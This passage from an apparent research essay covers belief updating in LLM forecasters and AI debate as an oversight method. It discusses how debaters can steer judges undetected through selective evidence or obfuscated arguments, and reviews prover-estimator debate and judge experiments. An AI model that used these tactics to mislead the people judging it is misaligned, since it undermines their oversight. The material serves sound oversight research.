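Errors that depend on the belief itself cause a different problem. In the earlier example of cautious wording, the reader first records fixed beliefs of 80% and 20% as 77% and 23%. If the next readings are 78.5% and 21.5% and the final readings are correct, the corrected slope for the last update is 0.053 even though neither belief changed, so the remedy can't distinguish entrenchment from cautious early wording. Independence is also less plausible in the study by He and colleagues, where one reader assigned all the numbers for a text at once, than in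 the experiments here, where the reader handled each round separately.

### Regressing forecast errors on revisions

Economists often test for overreaction by regressing the forecast error on the latest revision, and a few have tried this with language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave Qwen3-32B series of numbers generated by a simple rule:

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

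The best forecast is zero when ρ is 0, whatever the past values were, and the latest value when ρ is 1. The model saw 40 values and forecast the next two. It then saw the first of those two and forecast the second again, so it had forecast the same value before and after receiving new information. A negative slope means the model tended to revise too far.

| Version of the model | Slope when ρ = 0 | Slope when ρ = 1 |
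|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.456 | −0.260 |
| Told that it is a rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 |
| Warned against extrapolating trends | −0.438 | −0.150 |
| Fine-tuned on correct forecasts | −0.073 | −0.027 |

A slope of −0.456 means that after an upward revision of 10, the forecast was too high by 4.6 on average. The slopes for intermediate values of ρ were also negative. The prompts made little difference in most cases, but after fine-tuning, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero.

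Random errors in the forecasts can produce negative slopes here too, because an error that makes the new forecast too high also makes the revision too large. When ρ is 0, the right forecast never changes, so if the two forecasts contained independent errors of equal size, the slope would be −0.5, close to what Gao and colleagues found. Random error is a less convincing explanation when ρ is 1, because the errors would need a standard deviation of about 15 to produce the observed slope, compared with 20 for the shocks that drive the series.

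Gao and colleagues also gave the model a year of monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates. For each extra percentage point of return in the latest month, the model raised its forecast for the next month by 0.39 points. After fine-tuning, it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points, since stocks that have just done well tend to fall back slightly. *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) had already found that models put too much weight on recent returns and that prompting rarely corrects this.

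Larger models may have less of this bias. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on older models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if each value carried over into the next more than it did, but larger models from the same companies were close to correct.

Forecasts of the wider economy show underreaction instead. *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (2023) compares a GPT model's expectations, based on *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1984 to 2021, with surveys of professional forecasters. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *What do LLMs expect for the economy?* (2023), the model's forecasts underreacted, as the professionals' consensus does. The model had probably read about many of the outcomes in training, which makes its errors harder to interpret.

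### Updating by formula

If a model misjudges how far to move, a program could do the arithmetic for it. Murphy tested this by replaying the same search results through two kinds of update. In the linguistic version, the model reads each result and writes down a new probability. In the explicit version, Gemini 3 Flash rates how typical the result would be if the answer were yes, from 0 to 10, and separately how typical it would be if the answer were no. A formula then updates the odds:

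log new odds = log old odds + α × log[(yes rating + 0.5) / (no rating + 0.5)]

Articles often repeat one another, so the number α reduces the weight of each one. Suppose a forecast starts at 50% and five articles each get ratings of 8 for yes and 4 for no. With α = 1, the forecast rises to 96%, which would be far too high if all five articles had copied the same story. With α = 0.35, it rises to 75%.

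The table shows the results on 80 questions, using a scale on which chance scores 50 and perfection 100.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting forecast only (market price or 50%) | 63.1 |
| Explicit, raw search results rated on their own | 63.1 |
| Explicit, raw results rated in light of all earlier ones | 63.1 |
| Explicit, summaries rated in light of earlier evidence | 65.7 |
| Linguistic | 70.4 |

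Murphy chose the best α for each explicit method using these same 80 questions, which gave those methods an advantage, but they still did worse. For raw results rated in light of all earlier ones, the best α was zero, so the formula worked best when it gave the evidence no weight. A better rater might narrow the gap. The experiment shows that these ratings measured the strength of the evidence poorly, not that Bayes' rule is a bad way to combine it.

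An explicit update doesn't always prevent drift either. Bayes' rule prevents drift only if the probabilities for all the possible pieces of evidence add up to 100%, both when the answer is yes and when it is no, and typicality ratings don't have to meet this condition. If articles about an event nearly always seem more typical of a world where it happens, the forecast will rise after nearly any article the search finds.

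Linguistic updates can be erratic, though. In one of Murphy's sample runs, the model forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Its forecast fell from 50% to 5% after the first search, then rose to 65% when it found the president's order to rename the gulf. The forecast stayed there through several inconclusive searches, then dropped to 28% in the final answer. The last search had shown that the site used static map images, but much of the final drop came from combining concerns the model already had. A test that attributed the whole drop to the last search would overstate the model's reaction to it.

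In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), GPT-4o moved further on new evidence than a program that applied Bayes' rule explicitly. The model gave a 96% probability to the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, but only 51% after experimental evidence was added to its prompt, as if it had no prior view. The program combined the model's original belief with the evidence and arrived at 74%. That figure depends on how much weight the program gave the original belief, so it isn't necessarily correct. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update within a prompt, but current models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates.

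### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they use different standards. EvolveCast measures how far models are from a crowd, Gao and colleagues compare forecasts with outcomes, and Akke and colleagues test a model's beliefs against its own earlier ones. A model could lag behind a crowd because it has read less, and still overreact to what it has read.

Other measures don't capture the size of updates. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models' updates are more consistent with the theorem, measuring consistency as the correlation between the updates a model makes and the updates it should make. That correlation would be perfect even if every update were half the right size. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used the same measure in games with hidden information and found that updating became less Bayesian as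 the games went on. It also measured size separately and found that the updates shrank.

The strength of the evidence probably matters too. Akke and colleagues cite experiments with playing cards in which people moved too much on weak signals and too little on strong ones. Treating all signals as equally strong can cause both errors. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and treats every signal as 70% reliable. It will move to 70% after one signal, which is an overreaction if the signal justifies 60% and an underreaction if it justifies 90%. A few noisy experiments in a space of thousands are weak evidence, so this habit would be consistent with the overreaction that Akke and colleagues found.

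The kind of evidence and its order also affect how much models revise their beliefs. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, asked models to play households and chief executives. The models gave more weight to information about their own situation than to information about the whole economy, and they gave each source less weight when they received several at once. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that the probability of a conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, whereas a Bayesian would reach the same belief in either order.

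In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025), information from outside tools tended to raise a model's belief in the correct answer when that belief started low and to reduce it when it started high. Measurement error could explain some of this, since the highest measured beliefs are often overestimates. If the drops are real, the models gave the tools too much weight, because a rational reasoner's belief in the truth should rise on average.

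The agents in FutureSim seem to contradict this, because they kept bad forecasts they should have dropped. But those forecasts were in files that the agents consulted, while GPT-4o's view about health and lifespan came from its training. Models may give too much weight to whatever is in their context, whether new data or an old forecast. Akke and colleagues call a similar tendency *context-stickiness*. When they removed the table of past results from the prompt and let the model learn from the data only through a statistical tool, it became more likely to try unfamiliar options. Goel and colleagues also saw agents treat their own old notes as established facts.

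If this explanation is right, the same model should underreact when its earlier forecast is in the prompt and overreact when it isn't. A researcher could check by running FutureSim both ways, giving the agents the same news each time, and regressing each revision on the one before. The slope should be positive with the earlier forecasts in the prompt and negative without them.

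## What a debate should do to a judge's belief

Debaters choose what to say to help their side. A judge who knows this can allow for it, so conservation of expected evidence still applies, and the judge's expected posterior before the debate must equal the prior.

The debaters' skill doesn't change the judge's average posterior. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and hears one advocate argue for yes. A mediocre advocate makes a convincing case 80% of the time when yes is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. A convincing case should move the judge to 80%, and an unconvincing one to 20%. A brilliant advocate makes a convincing case 90% of the time when yes is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A convincing case should then move the judge only to 52.9%, and an unconvincing one to 33.3%. The average posterior is 50% with either advocate. The brilliant advocate makes a convincing case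 more often, but a judge who expects this should move less after hearing one.

### Three tests for a judge

When the first speech begins, the judge usually knows the question, which debater argues for which answer, and who speaks first. If K stands for all of this information, then

E[posterior − prior | K] = 0

The update should therefore have no correlation with any number that the judge could have worked out from K. A researcher can choose such a number, x, and run a regression over many debates:

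update = a + b × x + noise

Both a and b should be zero. Three choices of x give three useful tests.

| x | Values | Meaning of a positive b | Meaning of a negative b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 to 1 | Beliefs move further the way they leaned | High beliefs fall and low ones rise |
| Side advocated | +1 for yes, −1 for no | The judge trusts the advocate too much | The judge distrusts the advocate too much |
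| Speaking order | +1 if the debater for yes speaks last, −1 if first | The judge favors the last speaker | The judge favors the first speaker |

A judge can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a judge moves 15 percentage points toward the side a lone advocate argues, and half of the advocates, chosen at random, argue for yes. The average update is zero, and so is the slope when updates are regressed on the prior. But the slope is 0.15 when updates are regressed on the advocate's side, coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no.

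The researcher should record the prior after the judge learns which answer each advocate will defend. If advocates choose their own sides and choose correctly 80% of the time, hearing that an advocate will argue for yes should move the judge from 50% to 80% before any speech. A researcher who recorded the prior earlier would mistake this 30-point rise for gullibility. Assigning sides evenly avoids the problem. Carro and colleagues did this by running each consultancy twice, once for each answer.

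As with forecasters, the tests can't use facts hidden from the judge, such as which debater is the stronger model.

The test on the prior needs particular care when many judges start out wrong. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a false view of the topic. Suppose such judges start at either 80% or 20%, although the statement is true half the time in both groups. If a debate points the right way 80% of the time, judges who start at 80% end at 94.1% or 50%, with equal probability. Their estimates fall by 7.9 points on average, and the estimates of those who start at 20% rise by the same amount. The slope on the prior is −0.26 because the priors are wrong, even though every judge responds correctly to the debate.

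Speaking order is easier to test because a researcher can show the judge the same arguments in both orders. Carro and colleagues did this with their 100 pairs of statements, which gave them 200 debates. Since the debaters had written each round's arguments at the same time, swapping them changed only the order in which the judge read them. If a judge leans five points toward whichever side comes last, its final beliefs in the two versions will differ by ten points. Comparing the two versions cancels out differences between questions, so this test needs fewer debates than a regression.

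When debaters take turns, the same rule applies between speeches. A judge who has heard only the case for yes knows that a case for no is coming. If the judge's belief typically first rises from 50% to 70%, then falls back to 50% after the reply, it shows no overall drift, but it should have moved less after the opening speech. Recording the belief after every speech would reveal this overreaction.

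### Drift toward the truth

As with forecasts, if a researcher groups debates by the correct answer, judges' beliefs should drift toward that answer within each group. The researcher would have reason to worry if they didn't.

Suppose a judge starts with a 50% belief that the answer is yes, and the debate points to the right answer 80% of the time. The judge should end at 80% if the debate points to yes and at 20% if it points to no. Someone who knows that the answer is yes expects the judge to end at 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% on average. If the answer is no, the average is 32%. The two answers are equally likely under the judge's prior, so the two averages combine to 50%, which is the prior itself.

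Hart and Rinott give a general rule for how the two expectations differ. If the judge's prior is p, someone who knows the statement is true multiplies the judge's probability of ending at q by q/p. In the example, the judge's prior is 50% and the judge sees a 50% chance of ending at 80%, so the informed observer sees a chance of 50% × 0.8/0.5 = 80%.

The judge's average belief in the right answer keeps rising over several rounds of debate. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves that this holds even if the pieces of evidence are of different kinds and depend on one another. A second round that is independent of the first and just as reliable raises the average from 68% to 76.5%.

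A judge's belief in the truth can rise on average even if most debates lower it. In an example from Francetich and Kreps, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded to land on five a fifth of the time instead of a sixth. If it is loaded, she still has an 80% chance of throwing something other than a five, which would lower her belief to 9.6%. A five would raise it to 11.8%, so her belief in the truth rises on average, to 10.06%.

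They also limit how badly evidence can mislead a rational person. By their formula, a judge who starts at 50% has at most a 23% chance of ending below 5% on the right answer. Calibration sets a tighter limit of about 5%, because an answer that a calibrated judge puts at 5% or less is right at most 5% of the time. A judge who often ends up nearly certain of the wrong answer is therefore making a mistake, even if the judge's updates average zero.

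An observer who doesn't know the answer can also expect a debate to move the judge, if the two disagree. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that on a yes-or-no question, a person expects new evidence to move someone else's belief toward their own, and to move it further when the evidence is better. If an observer is at 80% and the judge is at 50%, the observer expects the debate in the example to take the judge to 60.8%. A debate that pointed the right way 90% of the time would take the judge to 69.2%, and a perfect one to 80%. An observer at 20% expects the judge to move just as far the other way. Both observers can be rational, so a debater who expects to persuade the judge isn't necessarily planning to mislead anyone.

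*How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026) tested whether people have these expectations. Participants predicted how someone else's belief would change after receiving new information. When participants started with the same belief as the other person, they expected no change on average. When they started with different beliefs, they expected the other person to move toward their own belief, but they expected accurate information to have only slightly more effect than poor information. People may therefore underestimate how much a better debate would move a judge.

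### Steering decisions without any drift

An advocate can influence a rational judge's decisions without changing the judge's beliefs on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone whose chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor must report the full results of an investigation but can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to question.

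The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones.

| Result | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | All defendants | Judge's belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30% | 30% | 60% | 50% |
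| Clearing | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent. Yet the average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30, the same as the prior. The judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it, so the prosecutor isn't deceiving the judge. The prosecutor benefits by making the evidence just strong enough to convict.

Conservation of expected evidence still limits what the prosecutor can achieve. The judge convicts only if their belief in guilt is at least 50%, and that belief must average 30%, so the judge can convict at most 0.30/0.50 = 60% of defendants. If the judge required 90% confidence, the limit would be a third of defendants, and at most one in ten of those convicted would be innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a prosecutor who could hide results or lie would do no better against a rational judge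 who expected this.

None of the three tests would detect the prosecutor's influence, because no fact known in advance predicts the judge's update. The effect appears only in the decisions, and it depends on the verdict being all or nothing. If the prosecutor's reward were the judge's probability of guilt, it would average 30% whichever investigation the prosecutor chose. Developers could therefore reduce the incentive for this kind of steering by rewarding debaters with the judge's probability instead of a win or a loss. Debaters that knew the answer would still have a reason to favor it, since in the earlier example the true side averages 68% and the false side 32%.

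### Selective evidence

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report everything, but an advocate in a debate can usually leave things out. Suppose an advocate for yes has three independent reports, each right 70% of the time, and can show the judge only one. The advocate shows a report that favors yes if there is one, and otherwise shows nothing.

A judge who starts at 50% should move to 59.7% on seeing the report. The advocate would have at least one favorable report 97.3% of the time if yes is right and 65.7% of the time if it is wrong, and 0.973/(0.973 + 0.657) is 59.7%. Moving to 70% would be right if the advocate had picked the report at random. If the advocate shows nothing, the judge should fall to 7.3%. The advocate has something to show 81.5% of the time and nothing the other 18.5%, so the judge's posteriors average to 50%.

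A naive judge who moves to 70% after a favorable report and stays at 50% otherwise will end up at 66.3% on average. The test on the side advocated would detect this upward drift of about 16 points. Demski's advice to compare an advocate's case with the case one should have expected leads to the same correction.

The right discount depends on how many reports the advocate had to choose from. With ten, the advocate almost always has a favorable one, so seeing it should move the judge only to 50.7%. If the judge wrongly assumes there were three, the average posterior will be about 59%, a drift of nine points toward the advocate's side. This judge applies Bayes' rule correctly but has the wrong expectations about the evidence, and Molavi showed that such expectations can explain almost any pattern of beliefs. A language model can produce and discard many arguments before it presents one, and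 the judge may not know how many.

One remedy is to let someone with the opposite interest present evidence too. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common view that such competition brings out all the relevant facts, assuming that the decision maker can verify what each party presents. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows the relevant issues and what each party wants. For example, a judge who knows that an advocate has three reports can ask for all of them and assume that any missing one is unfavorable. They also found that competition generally isn't enough if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

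Gentzkow and Kamenica draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same work, that the truth comes out fully if at least one party wants it known, whatever it turns out to be. Two debaters with opposite answers meet this condition. A defense lawyer could undo the prosecutor's plan by ordering a second, accurate test for everyone with an incriminating result. This would clear the half of them who are innocent and reduce convictions from 60% to 30%.

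These results need two well-informed debaters who would lose more than they gain by misreporting the facts (Vaccari, 2023). A language model can make a false claim without such a loss, so debate depends on the opponent's ability to expose the falsehood.

### The side test in consultancy and debate

The test on the side advocated is most useful for consultancy, where the judge hears only one side. A gullible judge that moves 15 points toward every speech clearly fails it. In a debate, the same judge moves 15 points one way and then 15 points back, so it passes the test without having learned to discount advocacy. If one debater failed to reply, the judge would still move 15 points toward the other.

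In a debate, x has to record something else, such as which answer the debater labeled "A" defends. A nonzero slope would then show that the judge favors a label or, if the judge knows which model is which, gives one model too much credit. A researcher would need to measure the judge's belief after the first speech of each debate to compare how much the judge trusts advocates in the two settings.

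A zero slope in consultancy also doesn't mean that the judge learns much. A judge who ignores the consultant has a zero slope, and so does one who separates good cases from bad ones. Only the second judge's belief rises when the consultant is right and falls when it is wrong, so a researcher needs questions with known answers to tell the two judges apart.

### Betting on the direction of an error

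Even an honest opponent may be unable to show where an argument goes wrong. To win in the earlier example about counting primes, the opponent has to know which half of the range has a false count and point to it. Suppose instead that a debater claims an enormous number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know the argument is wrong somewhere. But finding a factor could be beyond any computer, so the opponent can only guess which range to challenge. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

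Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, argues for an answer. The other, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. The game has five steps:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
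2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, then divides the claim into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, which together imply a new probability for the original one.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with the estimator's probability for that claim.
5. At the last level, human judgment settles the claim in place of the estimator's new probability.

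In each round, the prover's expected reward is

scale × direction × (new probability − old probability)

where direction is +1 for "too low," −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right." The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. If the estimator gives a claim 70%, the prover says this is too high, and the estimator's next answers imply 60%, the prover gains 0.10 times the scale. If the prover had said "too low," it would have lost the same amount.

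The prover must choose a direction before it sees the new probabilities, so it is betting on how the estimator will revise its belief. If the estimator's revisions have the martingale property given the prover's information, these bets earn nothing on average. The game therefore penalizes the estimator's errors only when the prover can predict their direction.

This protects the estimator against an obfuscated argument. Suppose that exactly one of ten smaller claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, but also says that exactly one is false, so the original claim fails. Whichever claim the prover picks has a 90% chance of being true, so a bet that 90% is too low gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a blog post about the method, Brown-Cohen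 and Irving (2025) say that a lying prover's guesses about whether an estimate is too high or too low will be "no better than a coin flip."

An estimator could cheat by giving low probabilities to a true argument. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the larger claim has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would require errors in a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. For a ten-step proof in which every step has to hold, ρ is 10.

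The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an estimator that lies early gains less from the lie than it loses when the prover catches it later. In a game with d levels of division, an honest prover with a stable argument can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. If a prover answers only a fraction c of the questions correctly, a good estimator can limit it to about c times that amount, so a prover earns the most by answering honestly. This limit holds even when a dishonest prover's arguments are unstable, but the game may reject a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable version.

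The difference in rewards can be too small to train on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 but 100,000 when it is 10. In theory, the computation the estimator needs also rises roughly eightfold with each extra claim in a division. They prove that a good estimator exists, but the procedure in their proof needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can use it to build one. An earlier version of their main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which they have since corrected.

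Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the mathematics in a comment on the blog post but didn't think it should change many minds about how serious the problem is. Barnes later added that the method doesn't solve the original examples. Irving told another reader that the prover and the estimator need similar abilities and knowledge, because a much stronger prover could find errors that the estimator can't anticipate.

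Charlie Steiner raised the problem of biased human judges. If people always rate unpleasant claims as improbable, for example, the prover can choose claims that trigger this bias. The estimator then loses if it gives the correct probability, because the judge will disagree. It may also lose if it predicts the judge's answer, because that answer may contradict the estimator's earlier probabilities. Irving agreed that systematic human bias is a big issue and could make the method unsafe.

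## How judges' beliefs moved in debate experiments

Carro and colleagues recorded what 507 people and eight language models believed before and after AI advocates argued in front of them. People chose the right answer more often after a debate, but most of the models showed no clear improvement. The researchers asked for a choice and a confidence rating rather than a probability, so it is hard to tell whether some of the judges' beliefs drifted.

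### People who started out right or wrong

The questions covered ten advances in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each person first said whether the advance had happened, then chose between two narrower statements, one true and one false. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided the idea wasn't viable. Someone who thinks nobody ever built such an aircraft will tend to choose the false statement.

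Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the statements over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 54 who had first chosen the false statement, 19 switched to the true one, while 4 of the other 38 switched to the false one.

In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These 80 judges changed their minds more often than the debate judges, but 18 switched to the false statement and 16 to the true one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debate. With groups this small, chance could easily explain the nine-point difference in final accuracy, but it is a less convincing explanation for why accuracy rose 16 points after debate and fell 2.5 points after consultancy.

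Rational judges would also move toward the truth on average, but these judges' movement was predictable from something they could see, namely which claim was more impressive. In all ten topics, the true view is that the advance has happened or is under way, so judges who moved toward the truth also moved toward the more impressive claim. A judge with an accurate prior would not move toward the more impressive claim on average. The most likely explanation is that judges started out underestimating what scientists had achieved, and the debates corrected them. If they simply favored impressive claims, accuracy should have risen in consultancy too.

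### Models told what to believe

The models answered most questions correctly even before the debates. Without any special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85.3% of the time before a debate and 78.9% afterward, though this drop may be due to chance (p = 0.068). GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and the other three proprietary models showed no clear change.

Carro and colleagues gave each model a true or false general view in its standing instructions so that some judges would start out wrong. The table shows the results for three of the models and for the people who read debates. The last two columns are rough conversions of each group's average confidence into its average belief in the true statement. Conversion A treats a confidence of 80 as a probability of 80%. Conversion B treats a confidence of zero as 50%, so 80 becomes 90%. Both assume that judges were equally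 confident whether their answers were right or wrong.

| Judge | General view | Chose the true statement | Belief, conversion A | Belief, conversion B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 51.2% → 56.6% | 56.5% → 63.4% |
| People | False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 43.3% → 47.8% | 31.6% → 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 80.3% → 78.0% | 85.9% → 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 25.8% → 25.0% | 19.5% → 16.5% |
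| GPT-5.2 | True | 86.4% → 99.5% | 76.6% → 80.0% | 81.5% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | False | 16.7% → 5.6% | 31.9% → 27.6% | 24.3% → 16.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | True | 97.0% → 100% | 95.0% → 94.2% | 96.0% → 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 3.5% → 20.2% | 8.8% → 27.5% | 6.2% → 23.9% |

The published averages don't show whether Claude's beliefs became more entrenched. Its choices moved toward its starting view in both groups, which suggests entrenchment, but its confidence fell at the same time. The gap between the two groups' beliefs shrinks from 54.5 to 53.0 points under conversion A and grows from 66.4 to 69.2 under conversion B. GPT-5.2's beliefs became more entrenched under both conversions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o corrected many of their false answers, while Gemini 3 Flash barely moved.

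Chance could also explain Claude's shifts in this experiment (p = 0.50 for judges with the true view and 0.13 for those with the false one). The shifts were larger and statistically significant when the researchers asked about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. In that version, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% for judges with the true view and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% for those with the false one.

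Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Judges with the true view fell from 92% to 75%, and those with the false view rose from 11% to 21%. This is consistent with Claude tending to defer to whichever side it heard, since half of the consultants argued for the false statement.

The judges' instructions make all of these results harder to interpret. After the debate, the prompt showed the judge its earlier answer and told it to take that belief into account, but allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its starting view may therefore just be following the prompt. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have found the instructions contradictory.

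The same prompt told judges not to rely on general knowledge, but the question they answered before the debate had no such restriction. Like forgetting, this difference can make a judge's belief drift even if the judge handles the debate without error. If the models without an implanted view also received this prompt, the restriction may explain why Claude's accuracy fell.

### When judges talk to each other

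Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the debate in groups of two to four before giving a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and barely changed after the discussion, at 62.2%. Their confidence rose from 56 to 66 after the debate and to 71 after the discussion, so the discussion, much like consultancy, made them more confident without making them more accurate.

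Combining people's separate answers worked at least as well. The researchers put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterward. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

Three copies of Claude showed a different pattern. The researchers gave two of them one general view and the third the opposite view. During the debate, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.1% for copies with the true view and fell from 10.9% to 3.9% for copies with the false one. The discussion then more than reversed these changes, bringing accuracy to 84.7% and 15.3%, respectively. An observer who knew only a copy's starting view could have predicted the direction of both changes.

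The copies tended to give in to the majority. A copy whose answer was in the minority after the debate switched 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the others. When the group had to agree, minority copies switched 53.8% of the time and the others 5.1%, and the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. A majority was weak evidence because the copies were the same model with different instructions, so disagreement from the others was less of a reason to reconsider than it normally is.

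Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in groups of seven that mixed different models, each with a different demographic profile. Different models may make different mistakes, which would make their disagreement more informative. But the researchers changed the models and the profiles together, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people with stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. These judges decided whether claims were true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued one or both sides, citing web pages that included misinformation,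 and the judges could ask questions.

The researchers collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. To calculate Brier scores, they treated a judge's confidence as the probability that the judge's answer was right.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

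Judges in consultancy scored poorly mostly because they were overconfident. Someone who was right 60.0% of the time and always reported 60% confidence would score 0.240, far better than the judges' 0.335.

A bad starting belief doesn't explain such a large decline. Suppose a judge is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.28. The judge then gets evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Confidence should rise to 90.3% if the evidence supports the judge's answer and fall to 63.2% if it doesn't. The expected score improves to 0.238. More generally, if judges are overconfident and give their chosen answer at least 50%, evidence that they weigh correctly can't worsen their expected Brier score. The decline in consultancy therefore suggests that judges misjudged how much weight to give a consultant's case.

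Rahman and colleagues also report how judges responded to consultants on each side. Those figures are enough to calculate how many judges chose the consultant's answer before and after the session.

| Judges | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.9% → 83.9% | 39.1% → 62.6% |
| Mainstream | 63.0% → 86.1% | 36.1% → 71.4% |
| Skeptical | 60.9% → 81.8% | 42.3% → 53.2% |

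Overall, the share of judges choosing the consultant's answer rose from 50.2% to 73.0%. It rose about as much when the consultant was wrong as when it was right, so judges moved toward the consultant without telling good cases from bad ones. This comes close to failing the test on the side advocated, but that test needs probabilities, not just choices. A rational judge could switch answers after moving from 49% to 51%, so a change in choices doesn't prove that the average belief drifted. The worse Brier score makes it unlikely that such small shifts explain the result. Judges may have assumed that an AI consultant would usually be right, although half of the consultants were wrong by design.

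In consultancy, mainstream judges moved furthest toward consultants who were wrong, which explains why their accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while skeptics' accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. In debate, both groups' accuracy rose by about seven percentage points. But Rahman and colleagues found no significant effect of a judge's general view on accuracy in either setting, and no significant difference between the settings (p = 0.13).

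In consultancy, judges who started out right were more likely to switch to the wrong answer if they were less confident. Of those with a confidence of 40% or less, 40.7% switched, compared with 26.7% of those above 70%. In debate, the figures were 11.8% and 13.1%. Less confident judges should switch more often, because weaker evidence is enough to change their answer, so the difference in consultancy isn't a fault in itself.

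Practice and selection may account for some of debate's advantage over consultancy. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. However, judges started with similar accuracy in the two sets of sessions.

### First and last speakers

An earlier experiment tested whether speaking order affects the verdict. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In some debates the models took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first within each round. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, and in five of the six pairs the second speaker won significantly more than half.

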